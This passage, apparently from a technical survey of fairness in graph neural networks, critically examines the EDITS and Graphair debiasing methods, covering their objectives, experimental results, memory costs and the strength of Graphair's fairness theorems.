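where f can be any function whose output never changes faster than its input. For income, f(x) = x gives 50 − 40 = 10, the same answer as pairing the values. EDITS trains a one-layer neural network for each feature to act as f. It limits the network's weights to a fixed range so that the output can't change too quickly. This makes the estimate proportional to the true distance, not equal to it. The network works much like an adversary, since it learns to separate the groups while the rest of the procedure makes them harder to separate.

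EDITS alternates between training these networks and changing the graph. It multiplies each feature by a weight between 0 and 1, chosen to minimise

L + μ₁‖X̃ − X‖² + μ₂‖Θ‖₁,

where L is the estimated distance summed over the features, X̃ is the edited feature matrix and Θ holds the weights. The second term penalises large departures from the original features. The third favours small weights.

For the links, EDITS minimises a similar expression,

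L + μ₃‖Ã − A‖² + μ₄‖Ã‖₁,

where Ã is the edited adjacency matrix. During training, its entries can take fractional values, which lets the procedure make small adjustments to links instead of searching through every possible graph. The penalties keep Ã close to the original and limit the total weight of its links.

At the end, EDITS sets the z smallest feature weights to zero, which removes those features. It then uses a threshold r to turn the fractional links back into ordinary ones. If r is 0.5 and the largest fall in any link's value is 0.4, EDITS deletes every link whose value fell by more than 0.2. It adds missing links by a similar rule, based on the largest increase. Because the threshold is relative, for any r below 1 EDITS deletes the link that weakened most, even if every change was tiny.

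The penalties largely determine how much bias remains. On the German dataset, reducing μ₁ from 100 to 0.00001 lowered ΔDP from 35.3 to 2.9 points but also lowered F1 from 81.7 to 76.2. At μ₁ = 100, attribute bias was the same as in the original graph. Setting μ₁ to 0.1 gave a ΔDP of 4.6 points and an F1 of 80.0. Dong and colleagues found the trade-off fairly stable between 0.001 and 0.1.

EDITS needs each person's group but never uses the task labels, and Dong and colleagues tuned it only on their two bias measures. The penalties therefore discourage changes to all the original data equally, whether or not a link or feature helps with the task. Optimising an entry for every pair of people also takes a lot of memory, and EDITS ran out of memory on the full Pokec graphs in *A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

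### Results on six graphs

Dong and colleagues tested EDITS on five of the usual graphs and on UCSD34, the Facebook network with gender as the sensitive attribute. For Pokec, they used the small samples of 7,659 and 6,185 people. The table shows the results for a GCN, with AUC in per cent and the gaps in points.

| Graph | Attribute bias | Structural bias | AUC | ΔDP | ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
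| Pokec-z | −23% | −10% | 67.83 → 67.38 | 5.70 → 2.74 | 4.88 → 2.87 |
| Pokec-n | −22% | −14% | 63.24 → 61.82 | 3.36 → 0.91 | 3.97 → 1.10 |
| UCSD34 | −9% | −7% | 63.33 → 62.43 | 1.27 → 0.27 | 1.40 → 0.39 |
| German | −62% | −66% | 74.46 → 71.01 | 43.14 → 2.04 | 33.75 → 0.63 |
| Credit | −77% | −47% | 73.62 → 70.16 | 12.93 → 9.13 | 10.65 → 7.88 |
| Bail | −59% | −53% | 86.91 → 85.96 | 7.89 → 5.39 | 5.58 → 3.36 |

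They repeated the test using two other ordinary GNN architectures as the backbone, the model that receives the cleaned graph. These were GraphSAGE and the graph isomorphism network (GIN), which adds up neighbours' vectors instead of averaging them. Both gaps fell in all 18 combinations of graph and backbone. AUC fell in 13 of them, by at most 3.5 points. These results support the claim that one cleaned graph can serve several models, though the remaining gap depends on the model. On German, ΔDP after cleaning was 2.0 points with GCN, 8.3 with GraphSAGE and 1.3 with GIN.

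Dong and colleagues tested feature editing and link editing separately on German, Credit and extended versions of the two synthetic networks. Each reduced ΔDP on its own, and editing only the links reduced structural bias more than editing only the features did.

Dong and colleagues take the parallel falls in data bias and prediction gaps as evidence that their measures are valid. Both fell on every graph, but often by very different proportions. On Credit, attribute bias fell by 77% and ΔDP by only 29%. On UCSD34, attribute bias fell by 9% and ΔDP, which was already small, by 79%. The match is better in absolute terms, since ΔDP fell by the most points on German and Credit and by the fewest on UCSD34. Even so, a user can't predict from the fall in measured bias how fair a model will be.

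*Mitigating Bias in Graph Hyperdimensional Computing* (2025), which proposes a different fairness method, compared EDITS with a plain GCN over ten splits of the data and found similar reductions on some of the same graphs. With EDITS, ΔDP fell from 37.9 to 2.9 points on German and from 12.3 to 9.1 on Credit. On Bail it fell from 9.0 to 6.7, but ΔEO rose from 5.7 to 9.5. On the basketball graph, ΔDP barely changed, from 3.0 to 2.8 points, while accuracy dropped from 72.8% to 63.5%.

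The large improvement on German is less impressive than it looks. Seven in ten customers are good credit risks, so a lender who approves everyone has an accuracy of 70%, an F1 of about 82.4 and no gap between the groups. EDITS had an accuracy of 70.2% in the ten-split test, compared with 71.4% for the plain GCN, and an F1 of 82.4 with a GCN in the original test. The AUC of 71 shows that the model can still rank customers by risk to some extent, but its decisions may be little better than approving everyone.

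On Credit, EDITS modestly reduced ΔDP without moving towards a constant prediction. *FairGSE* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often each method gives a positive prediction to someone whose true label is negative. This false positive rate was 46.0% for a plain GCN and 42.7% for EDITS, while ΔDP fell from 14.6 to 11.5 points. FairSIN, another fairness method, had a ΔDP of 0.5 but a false positive rate of 99.8%.

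### What a feature-by-feature comparison misses

Multiplying a feature by a positive weight doesn't remove information about S. A weight of 0.1 divides both the distance between the groups and the spread within them by ten, and a model can undo this by using a larger weight. Small inputs may still influence training less, but only a weight of zero deletes the feature.

Sample runs that Dong published with the code for *EDITS* suggest that these deletions matter. Dividing the total distance by the average distance gives the number of features left, which shows that EDITS dropped four features on each of three graphs (German, Credit and Bail). On Credit, which kept nine features, the total fell from 0.0320 to 0.0208, but the average per feature fell only from 0.00246 to 0.00231. Removing four features of average bias would explain most of the fall in the total. ΔDP still fell from 13.3 to 10.1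 points, similar to the published result, although the paper reports a much lower average attribute bias of 0.00056.

A deeper problem is that features can jointly reveal S even when none does alone. In their appendix, Dong and colleagues write that if the distance is zero on every feature, "there would be no clue to distinguish between the two groups." An invented network of eight people in four pairs shows why this is wrong. The two people in each pair have the same features and know only each other.

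| Pair | Group (S) | Has a credit card | Owns a car |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In each group, half the people have a credit card and half own a car. The Wasserstein distance between the groups is therefore zero for both features, and so is attribute bias. Both people in a pair have the same values, so averaging changes nothing, and structural bias is also zero however many rounds the measure includes.

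Yet anyone who sees both columns can identify every person's group. Members of group 0 have both things or neither, and members of group 1 have exactly one. In symbols, with x₁ for the card and x₂ for the car,

S = |x₁ − x₂| = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁).

A linear model can't compute this, but a GNN with two hidden units can, since each term is a standard non-linear unit. If lenders had approved everyone in group 0 and nobody in group 1, a model trained on those decisions could reproduce them exactly, with a ΔDP of 100 points. Every link in the network joins members of the same group, so even the simple homophily count would have shown a problem that both of EDITS's measures miss.

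The distance that EDITS reduces is already zero for this data, so its fairness term would not change anything. EDITS also drops the z features with the smallest weights, which could hide S by chance, since removing either the card or the car column is enough. In a larger dataset, though, the distance term would lower the weights of features that differ visibly between the groups, so the card and car columns would probably remain.

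The problem comes from comparing one feature at a time, not from the Wasserstein distance. If each person is instead treated as a point with two coordinates, group 0 has the points (0, 0) and (1, 1), and group 1 has (0, 1) and (1, 0). Turning one group into the other requires moving each point by 1, so the joint distance is 1, although both separate distances are zero. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) describes the same limitation outside graph learning. Its adjustment makes each feature independent of the sensitive attributes, but two adjusted features may still depend on them jointly. The paper still adjusts features separately in its application, despite this limitation.

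Comparing all features jointly is difficult because the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of features. Credit has 13 features, which would allow 8,192 combinations if each were yes-or-no. German has 27, which would allow about 134 million, but it contains only 1,000 people. Most combinations would never occur in the data, so a reliable estimate of the joint distance would need strong assumptions about them.

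Perfectly balanced pairs like the card and car columns are probably rare, but small differences across many features can also reveal a person's group when combined. Suppose 25 independent features each follow a normal distribution, with group means 0.4 standard deviations apart. The best guess from any single feature is right 58% of the time, while the best guess from all 25 is right 84% of the time. EDITS would detect these differences and try to shrink them, but its average over features would greatly understate the remaining leak.

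*MAPPING* (2024) replaces the Wasserstein distance with distance covariance, which can measure dependence between whole vectors, and adds adversarial training. An adversary that takes all the features as input can also detect combinations such as the card and the car without anyone specifying them.

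## Graphair: learning which edges and features to change

Graphair, which Ling and colleagues proposed in 2023, replaces EDITS's feature-by-feature comparison with an adversary that takes all the links and features as input. A network learns to edit the graph so that the adversary can't predict S, while other parts of the training objective keep the graph informative.

Graphair trains three networks together. The augmentation model g takes the graph's adjacency matrix A and feature matrix X and produces the fair view, a changed graph with matrices A′ and X′. The adversary k predicts each person's group from A′ and X′. The encoder f processes both the original graph and the fair view, turning each into one vector per person.

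### From the graph to edit probabilities

Each training step begins with g. A GCN inside g gives each person a vector that combines their own features with those of their neighbours. Two small networks then process these vectors. One of them gives each person i a new vector z_i, and the link probabilities follow from

P(i and j have a link in the fair view) = σ(z_i · z_j),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). An inner product of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, an inner product of 0 gives 0.50 and one of −2 gives 0.12. The formula covers every pair of people, so Graphair can add links as well as remove them.

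The other small network gives each entry of X a probability of being kept. Graphair can therefore blank a feature for one person, such as person 3's district in the loan example, whereas FairAug's masking, like the random masking in *Deep Graph Contrastive Representation Learning*, can only blank a feature for everyone.

Graphair can't choose its changes freely, because the probabilities depend on vectors that averaging has already made similar. In the loan example, persons 1 and 2 have the same neighbours if each person counts as their own neighbour. A GCN therefore gives them identical vectors, although one earns 60 and the other 30. Graphair must then give them the same chance of a link to any third person and the same chance of keeping their income value. It also can't make the link between them unlikely, even though within-group links like this one expose S. The inner product of a vector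 with itself is never negative, so the link always has a probability of at least 0.5.

### Drawing a graph that training can still adjust

The adversary and the encoder take an actual graph as input, so Graphair makes a random draw of 0 or 1 for every link and every feature value. These draws make training difficult, because training works by calculating how a small change in each weight would change the result. Raising a link's probability from 0.80 to 0.81 usually leaves the draw unchanged, so the calculation returns zero and doesn't show how to adjust the weights.

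Graphair uses a solution from *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016), which separates the randomness from the probability. For a link with probability p, draw two random numbers, G₁ and G₂, each equal to −log(−log u) for a u chosen evenly between 0 and 1. Then include the link if

log p + G₁ > log(1 − p) + G₂.

This happens with probability exactly p. The comparison still gives a yes or a no, but it has a smooth counterpart:

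y = σ( [log p − log(1 − p) + G₁ − G₂] / τ ),

where τ is a setting called the temperature. Graphair rounds y to 0 or 1 when it builds the fair view, but calculates the effect of small changes as if it had used the unrounded y. This shortcut, the straight-through estimator, makes training possible at the price of slightly wrong gradients.

Suppose p is 0.8 and G₁ − G₂ is −0.7. With τ = 1, y is 0.67, which rounds to a link, and its slope with respect to the log-odds of p is 0.22. With τ = 0.1, y is 0.999 and the slope is only 0.01, but a draw near the borderline would have a slope of about 2.5. A low temperature brings y closer to the real draw but makes the gradients erratic, a trade-off that *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) describes as low bias with high variance. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* recommends starting with a high temperature and lowering it gradually. DIG, the library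 that contains Graphair's public code, sets the temperature to 1.

Ling and colleagues print a shorter formula with log p and only one random number. The same formula appears in *Data Augmentation for Graph Neural Networks* by Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2020), whose method GAUG learns to edit links to improve accuracy. Taken literally, the formula produces a link with probability 1 − e^(−p). Even a link with p = 1 would appear only 63% of the time, so every fair view would lose over a third of the links that g is supposed to keep. The version with two random numbers doesn't have this problem.

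### The adversary, and why it isn't enough

The adversary is a two-layer GCN that receives the fair view and gives each person a probability Ŝ of belonging to group 1. Its score is

L_adv = (1/n) · Σ [ S_i log Ŝ_i + (1 − S_i) log(1 − Ŝ_i) ],

which is 0 for perfect predictions and becomes more negative as they get worse. An adversary that gives everyone a probability of 0.5 scores −0.69. Training adjusts k to raise this number and g to lower it. Ling and colleagues chose this indirect approach because no dataset records which links and features cause the bias, so g has no correct edits to imitate.

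An adversary that assigns high probability to the wrong groups would score far below −0.69, but g could not keep the score that low. Reversing the adversary's answers would reveal everyone's group, and the next update of k would move in that direction. If the groups are the same size, a fully trained adversary scores at least −0.69 whatever g does, and at that minimum it can predict groups from A′ and X′ no better than by chance.

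In the card and car example, the adversary could combine the two columns to identify the groups, so training could push g to blank one of them.

But g could also keep the adversary from predicting the sensitive attribute by producing the complete graph with blank features, which is unbiased but useless. For the loan applicants, that means adding the eight missing links and blanking all incomes and districts, so the lender couldn't tell the six people apart either. Ling and colleagues add two more losses to prevent this.

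### Keeping people distinguishable

The contrastive loss requires the encoder to recognise each person after the edits. Let h_i be the vector that f gives person i in the original graph and h′_i the vector from the fair view. The similarity s of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, after both have passed through a small network. For each person, Graphair computes

l(h_i, h′_i) = −log( exp(s(h_i, h′_i)/τ) / [ Σ_j exp(s(h_i, h′_j)/τ) + Σ_{j≠i} exp(s(h_i, h_j)/τ) ] ).

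Here τ is a separate temperature for this loss. The value is low if person 3's original vector is much more similar to person 3's fair-view vector than to anyone else's vector in either graph. L_con averages l over all people and both directions, from the original to the fair view and back. GRACE uses the same loss, but neither of the two graphs it compares is the original.

Collapse keeps this loss high. If every person has the same vector in the fair view, person 3's original vector matches all six equally well, so the loss can't fall below log 6, or about 1.79. A good encoder could bring it close to zero on a graph whose nodes are easy to tell apart.

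The reconstruction loss compares the graphs directly:

L_rec = −Σ_i Σ_j [ A_ij log P_ij + (1 − A_ij) log(1 − P_ij) ] + λ · ‖X − X′‖²,

where P_ij is the link probability from g and λ sets the importance of the features. Giving one of the eight missing links a probability of 0.99 costs 4.6, compared with 0.01 for giving an existing link the same probability. This loss preserves individual links and feature values, whether or not they help to tell people apart. The contrastive loss allows a link to disappear if the encoder can still recognise the people it joined.

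Neither loss uses the task labels. In the loan example, Graphair would be trained without data on who repaid, so it would preserve an unusual hobby as readily as a feature that predicts repayment, provided that both distinguish people equally well. GAUG's objective, by contrast, includes the error in predicting the labels. Leaving the labels out lets one set of vectors serve several tasks, but nothing in Graphair's training protects the information that any particular task needs.

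### The combined objective

Graphair puts the three losses together as

min over f and g, max over k, of α·L_adv + β·L_con + γ·L_rec.

In each step, Ling and colleagues updated f and g with k fixed, then updated k with f and g fixed. They set β to 1 and searched over 0.1, 1 and 10 for each of α, γ and λ, which gives 27 combinations. DIG's defaults are α = 20, β = 0.9, γ = 0.7 and λ = 1. Its code also updates k first, and does so ten times instead of once in the first round.

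The sample run in DIG's *Tutorial for Fair Graph representations* shows how large the loss terms can be. In the first round on the basketball graph, the adversary's loss (L_adv with the sign changed) was 0.727, slightly worse than the 0.693 from predicting 0.5 for everyone. The contrastive loss was 7.04. Guessing at random among the 805 candidate vectors would give 6.69, so the encoder could not yet pick out the right matches. With the default weights, the adversarial term amounts to 14.5, the contrastive term to 6.3 and the two reconstruction terms together to 0.8. Training is driven by how quickly each term changes, not by its size, but the default weights clearly put more emphasis on hiding S than on copying the original graph.

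Ling and colleagues found that changing β traded accuracy against fairness. Setting γ to zero made both worse, even though it removes the reconstruction loss, which pulls the fair view back towards the biased original. They explain that without this loss, g produces graphs that deviate too much from the input. They did not report a run without the adversary, which would have shown how much of Graphair's fairness comes from hiding S and how much from learned edits in general.

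### Results on the basketball and Pokec graphs

The main experiment used NBA and the full versions of Pokec-z and Pokec-n. Ling and colleagues trained each method without task labels, then trained a small classifier on the fixed vectors it produced, using 20% of the labels on NBA and 10% on Pokec. Every method except FairWalk, which learns from random walks, used a three-layer GCN as its encoder.

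Each cell shows accuracy in per cent, then ΔDP and ΔEO in points, averaged over five runs. GCA is a contrastive method that adapts its edits to the graph but does not account for fairness. The last two rows show Graphair with one kind of edit switched off in each.

| Method | NBA | Pokec-z | Pokec-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 70.14 / 7.49 / 7.67 | 68.25 / 6.41 / 7.38 | 67.81 / 10.77 / 10.69 |
| GCA | 70.43 / 18.08 / 20.04 | 69.34 / 6.07 / 7.39 | 67.07 / 7.90 / 8.05 |
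| FairWalk | 64.54 / 3.67 / 9.12 | 67.07 / 7.12 / 8.24 | 65.23 / 4.45 / 4.59 |
| Graphair | 69.36 / 2.56 / 4.64 | 68.17 / 2.10 / 2.76 | 67.43 / 2.02 / 1.62 |
| Graphair without feature masking | 69.36 / 4.95 / 6.49 | 67.04 / 2.34 / 3.99 | 66.62 / 2.36 / 2.71 |
| Graphair without edge changes | 66.67 / 4.44 / 6.74 | 69.34 / 5.75 / 5.91 | 68.59 / 3.31 / 3.71 |

Graphair reduced ΔDP by 66% on NBA, 67% on Pokec-z and 81% on Pokec-n compared with GRACE, and lost less than one point of accuracy on each. It also had smaller gaps than FairDrop, NIFTY and FairAug on all three graphs. The best fixed method had a ΔDP of 4.4 points on Pokec-z and 4.1 on Pokec-n, about twice Graphair's.

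On NBA, Graphair led NIFTY by only 0.75 points in ΔDP, and NIFTY's result had a standard deviation of 1.5. The test set has about 180 players, so changing the prediction for one player moves that run's ΔDP by more than half a point. The two methods had nearly equal ΔEO, at 4.64 and 4.70. The NBA results are better evidence that Graphair matches the best fixed method than that it outperforms it.

For this table, Ling and colleagues chose the settings with the highest accuracy. The small gaps are more convincing because they did not pick the fairest of the 27 combinations, but the table doesn't show the smallest gap each method could reach. To show that, they plotted accuracy against ΔDP for all the settings they tried, and Graphair had the best trade-off on all three graphs.

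Graphair's reported standard deviations may understate how much its results vary. For ΔDP on Pokec-z, its standard deviation is 0.17 points, much lower than FairDrop's 1.83. DIG's evaluation code trains Graphair once and repeats only the final classifier with five random seeds. If the published figures came from the same routine, they leave out any variation from retraining Graphair, and the results of adversarial training often vary a lot between runs. A later paper, *Reproducibility Study Of Learning Fair Graph Representations Via Automated Data Augmentations* (2024), re-examined the claims about Graphair and also tried it on link prediction.

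The last two rows of the table show that the useful edits differ between graphs. On Pokec-z, nearly all the improvement in ΔDP came from changing links. Without link changes, ΔDP was 5.75 points, close to GRACE's 6.41, while switching off feature masking raised it by only 0.24. On NBA, both kinds of edit mattered about equally. Changing links lowered accuracy by about 1.2 points on each Pokec graph but raised it by 2.7 on NBA. A fixed rule that edits only links or only features would therefore suit some of these graphs better than others.

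### What the learned edits look like

Ling and colleagues then found that average sensitive homophily was lower in the fair views than in the originals for all three graphs. Graphair's objective has no term for homophily, so this result supports the reasoning behind FairDrop. Within-group links apparently helped the adversary predict S, and g learned to reduce their share.

The features changed in a similar way. Ling and colleagues took the ten features with the highest Spearman (rank-order) correlation with S and found that these correlations were lower in the fair view. Like EDITS, this check takes one feature at a time, so it can miss combinations of features that reveal S. The adversary's success rate on the finished fair view would have covered combinations too, but they did not report it.

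In one example from the NBA graph, a player's links lead mostly to players of the same group. FairDrop, which follows a fixed rule, removed most of these links. Graphair, which learns its edits, removed one and added a link to a player from the other group, which lowered the player's homophily but left the neighbourhood almost intact. Ling and colleagues selected this single neighbourhood as an illustration and did not report how many links Graphair added or removed in the whole graph, so it is unclear whether Graphair usually makes so few edits.

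### Memory, and training on samples

Graphair computes a probability for every possible link and a similarity for every pair of vectors, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of people. The NBA dataset has 403 players, so its adjacency matrix has only about 162,000 entries. Pokec-z has 67,797 people, so its matrix has 4.6 billion entries and takes 18 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. Storing the similarities between all the original and altered vectors in a single matrix, as DIG's code does, takes four times as much memory, and training needs further copies for the gradients.

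For the Pokec graphs, Ling and colleagues therefore trained on samples, or mini-batches. In their timing tests, a sampler picked 1,000 people and took a three-step random walk from each, for a sample of at most 4,000 people. Graphair treated the links among these people as if they were the whole graph. A sample's adjacency matrix has at most 16 million entries and takes up at most 64 megabytes.

With sampling, Graphair can add or remove a link only if both people are in the sample. On Pokec-z, a sample covers at most 6% of the users, so two strangers would appear together in roughly one sample in 290. Friends appear together more often because the walks follow existing links. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting fair views may differ slightly from those of full training. They expect the difference to be small if the samples are large enough, but they report no comparison that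 measures it.

Sampling solves Graphair's memory problem, but the method was still slower than all the others in the timing comparison. Ling and colleagues attribute this to its trained augmentation model. After training, only the encoder runs, which takes as much computation as an ordinary GNN.

To test Graphair on a larger scale, Ling and colleagues generated a network of a million people, whose full adjacency matrix would take up 4 terabytes. They assigned people to two groups at random and gave each person two features whose averages differed between the groups. Two people had a 0.1% chance of being linked if they were in the same group and a 0.01% chance otherwise, so everyone had about 550 neighbours, 91% of them from their own group. Ling and colleagues labelled each person by whether their second feature was above zero, then flipped 20% of the labels at random.

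| Method | Accuracy | ΔDP |
|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 60.4 | 47.1 |
| FairAug | 60.4 | 43.4 |
| FairDrop | 59.1 | 29.6 |
| NIFTY | 56.4 | 29.2 |
| Graphair | 60.4 | 15.6 |

Graphair had by far the smallest gap, though its standard deviation over three runs was 9 points. The test shows that sampling lets Graphair run on a million nodes. It is much weaker evidence that Graphair preserves useful information, because none of the methods preserved much. Predicting from a person's own second feature alone would be right 80% of the time, and always predicting the more common label would be right 58% of the time. The encoders scored about 60% or less, probably because averaging over 550 neighbours leaves little of a person's own value.

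The way the labels were generated also implies a base-rate gap of 15.6 points after the random flips, since the second feature is above zero for 76% of one group and 50% of the other. GRACE's predictions differed between the groups three times as much as the true labels did. Graphair's differed about as much as the labels, but the results varied so much between runs that the close match may be a coincidence.

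### Is Graphair pre-processing?

Ling and colleagues present Graphair as a way to modify biased data so that models can learn fair representations from it. By their definitions, the classifier receives the representation H = f(A, X), where A and X are the original links and features, and only f runs at inference. Graphair therefore differs from pre-processing, which would leave behind a cleaned graph for others to use.

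Zhao and colleagues distinguish two settings. In the modified-graph setting, which includes EDITS, a changed graph replaces the original for both training and later predictions. In the original-graph setting, changed copies help to train the model, but predictions use the original graph. Graphair belongs to the original-graph setting by its published definitions.

In DIG's implementation of Graphair, the evaluation function passes the original adjacency matrix and features to the encoder, then trains the final classifier on the resulting vectors to predict the task label. DIG's documentation describes this classifier as predicting "the sensitive label of nodes on the augmented graph data", which contradicts the code on both the label and the data. The fair view exists only inside the training function, which makes a new one in every round and takes no task labels. At the end, the program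 saves a model checkpoint and prints the accuracy and the gaps, but doesn't return a cleaned dataset.

So Graphair produces an encoder, which makes it closer to in-processing by the usual definition. A lender could apply the encoder to new applicants without knowing their group or running g again. Zhao and colleagues recommend the original-graph setting for changing networks like this, where editing the graph before each prediction may be impractical. The lender could also share the vectors, and others could train classifiers on them without using S. But they could not train their own GNN on a cleaned graph, as they could with EDITS.

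It also makes the protection less direct. The adversary's input is A′ and X′, not the vectors H that the classifier uses. H becomes fairer only because the contrastive loss trains f to produce similar vectors for each person in the original and fair views. If g regularly hides the district column, an encoder that relies on district will produce vectors that don't match, so training shifts it toward other information. This may also be why removing the reconstruction loss made ΔDP worse, since an encoder can't produce matching vectors from two graphs that have little in common.

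However, the match is never perfect, and the contrastive loss also rewards the encoder for keeping different people's original vectors apart, which it can do partly by encoding group membership. The small gaps on Pokec show that enough of the protection carried over to make the classifier's decisions there nearly equal across groups, but they don't show that H hides S. Ling and colleagues' fairness theorem doesn't show this either, because it concerns classifiers that take the fair view as input rather than H.

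Someone who wants a cleaned graph could still sample one from the trained g, but this would probably work badly for a large network. Pokec-z has 2.3 billion possible links, so even an average probability of 1% for the missing ones would add 23 million links, 26 times the number in the original graph.

Such low probabilities are hard to achieve with Graphair's formula. The average of z_i · z_j over all pairs, including each person paired with themselves, equals the squared length of the average vector, so it can't be negative. A probability of 1% requires an inner product of −4.6. If all the unlinked pairs in Pokec-z had that value, the linked ones would need an average above 11,000 to keep the overall average from being negative. Subtracting a constant from every inner product would avoid this, as would mixing the probabilities with the original links, which Zhao and colleagues do in GAUG.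 Graphair's published formula includes neither step. None of the published accuracy or fairness figures come from a new model trained on a fair view.

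## What Graphair's two theorems guarantee

Ling and colleagues support Graphair with two theorems. Theorem 1 connects the adversary's score to the fairness of every classifier that uses the fair view. It is correct apart from a misprint, but the limit it sets is weak. Theorem 2 connects the contrastive loss to the information the fair view keeps. It is true of any two graphs, so it guarantees nothing about Graphair in particular.

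### Reversing an unfair classifier

The idea behind Theorem 1 comes from *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018). Suppose a lender approves members of group 0 more often than members of group 1. Anyone who knows the decisions can then guess people's groups better than chance by guessing group 0 for those approved and group 1 for the rest. So if nobody can guess the groups from a graph better than chance, no classifier built from that graph can be unfair in this way.

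Ling and colleagues apply this to a classifier that takes A′ and X′ and gives each person i a score Ŷ_i between 0 and 1. In the theorem, ΔDP is the difference between the two groups' average scores. Let group 0 have the higher average. The reversed classifier, Ŝ_i = 1 − Ŷ_i, then works as an adversary, because people with low scores get a high probability of belonging to group 1. Its value of L_adv is

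L = (1/n) · [ Σ log Ŷ_i over group 0 + Σ log(1 − Ŷ_i) over group 1 ].

Two steps turn this into a statement about ΔDP. First, the logarithms are never positive, so giving both groups' averages the weight n′/n, where n′ is the size of the larger group, can only lower the total. Second, the logarithm curves downwards, so between e^(−M) and 1 it never falls below the straight line that joins its end points:

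log x ≥ M / (1 − e^(−M)) · (x − 1).

Replacing both logarithms with this line leaves only the groups' average scores, which combine into ΔDP:

L ≥ K · (ΔDP − 1), where K = n′M / (n · (1 − e^(−M))).

The best possible adversary scores at least as well as the reversed classifier, so its score L* satisfies the same inequality. Rearranging gives

ΔDP ≤ 1 + L*/K.

L* is negative, so the limit falls as the best adversary gets worse. M is the largest loss the theorem allows for any one person. In the proof, this means the classifier's scores can't come too close to 0 or 1.

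The printed theorem has e^M in the ΔDP term where it should have e^(−M). Since 1 − e^M is negative, the printed inequality would give ΔDP a lower bound but no upper bound. The derivation in the appendix has the correct exponent until its last sentence, which repeats the misprint.

### How much unfairness the limit allows

If two groups are equal in size and Graphair succeeds completely, the best adversary can only give everyone a probability of 0.5, and L* is −0.693. The table gives the gaps in percentage points.

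| Range of the classifier's scores | M | Largest ΔDP possible with such scores | Limit from Theorem 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 2.30 | 80 | 46 |
| 0.01 to 0.99 | 4.61 | 98 | 70 |
| 0.001 to 0.999 | 6.91 | 99.8 | 80 |

A gap of 46 points is larger than almost any that researchers have measured on the usual test graphs, with or without a fairness method. The limit is even weaker when the groups differ in size. If one group has 70% of the people, the first row's limit rises to 66 points. For yes-or-no decisions, the scores are exactly 0 and 1, so M is infinite and the theorem sets no limit.

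The true maximum in all these cases is zero. If the best possible adversary does no better than chance, the fair view contains no information about S, and every classifier gives the two groups the same average score. The proof doesn't establish this because it uses only one adversary, the reversed classifier, which can be badly overconfident. For example, its log-likelihood for a member of group 1 with a score of 0.9 is log 0.1, or −2.30. An adversary that made less confident predictions from the same scores would be penalized less.

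A theorem from before Graphair uses the same kind of adversary score much more efficiently. For two equal groups, the result of McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2017), in *Provably Fair Representations*, amounts to

ΔDP ≤ 1 − 2q,

where q is the number between 0 and ½ for which −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q) equals −L*. At L* = −0.693, q is ½ and the limit is zero, as it should be. At L* = −0.68, the limit is 16 points, compared with 47 from Theorem 1 for scores between 0.1 and 0.9. Even this better limit shows how little comfort there is in a score that looks like chance, since a difference of 0.013 leaves room for a gap of 16 points.

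### A simpler limit from the attacker's accuracy

Accuracy gives a limit that is easier to interpret. Let a classifier approve a share r₀ of group 0 and a smaller share r₁ of group 1. An attacker who guesses "group 0" for everyone approved is right about r₀ of group 0 and 1 − r₁ of group 1. The average of the two, called balanced accuracy, is

(r₀ + 1 − r₁) / 2 = (1 + ΔDP) / 2.

If a is the balanced accuracy of the best possible attacker, this can't exceed a, and therefore

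ΔDP ≤ 2a − 1

for every classifier that uses the same data. An accuracy of 50% guarantees a gap of zero, 55% allows 10 points and 75% allows 50. The limit needs no M and covers yes-or-no decisions.

McNamara and colleagues prove that the limit is tight, because the best attacker's guesses can be used as decisions, which then have a gap of exactly 2a − 1. In the loan example, the rule based on averaged incomes approves persons 1 to 4. An attacker who guesses "group 0" for these four and "group 1" for the other two is right about all of group 0 and two-thirds of group 1, a balanced accuracy of 83%. Doubling that and subtracting 100 gives 67 points, the ΔDP of the lender's rule.

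*FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) states the same limit using the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event between the two groups' data. This distance equals 2a − 1. EDITS compares one feature at a time, which can't replace this distance, since both of its measures are zero in the card and car example even though a is 100%.

A small ΔDP may still matter when approvals are rare. If a is 51%, the gap is at most 2 percentage points, but a lender could still approve 2% of one group and none of the other. McNamara and colleagues therefore prove a separate limit on the ratio between the groups' approval rates. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission uses this ratio in its 80 percent rule.

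The limit doesn't apply to ΔEO either. Suppose that half of each group repays. In group 0, those who repay live in district A and the others live in district B, while in group 1 the reverse is true. District then carries no information about group, so a is 50% and ΔDP is always zero. But a lender who approves everyone in district A and no one in district B approves all the people who would repay in group 0 and none of them in group 1, so ΔEO is 100 points. As Jovanović and colleagues note, a limit on ΔEO requires an attacker trained and tested only on people with positive labels. Graphair's adversary can't provide that limit because Graphair trains without task labels.

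### A beaten adversary is not a hidden attribute

Both limits depend on the best possible attacker, but Graphair trains only one attacker, a two-layer GCN. Another network may still predict the sensitive attribute when that one fails.

A GCN can fail badly on a complete graph. Adding the eight missing links among the six loan applicants, with their incomes and districts unchanged, makes a GCN give all six the same vector, so it can't separate the groups and scores −0.693. An attacker who looks only at the district column still guesses the group correctly for four of the six, which allows a ΔDP of 33 points. Graphair's contrastive loss would discourage this extreme case, but it would penalize less a milder version with enough extra links to blur the averages.

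The proof of Theorem 1 assumes that the best adversary does at least as well as the reversed classifier, so the adversary's architecture must be able to copy that classifier. A two-layer GCN can't copy the lender in the example, who reads each person's district directly. It generally can't copy a deeper network either, and the encoder in Ling and colleagues' tests has three layers.

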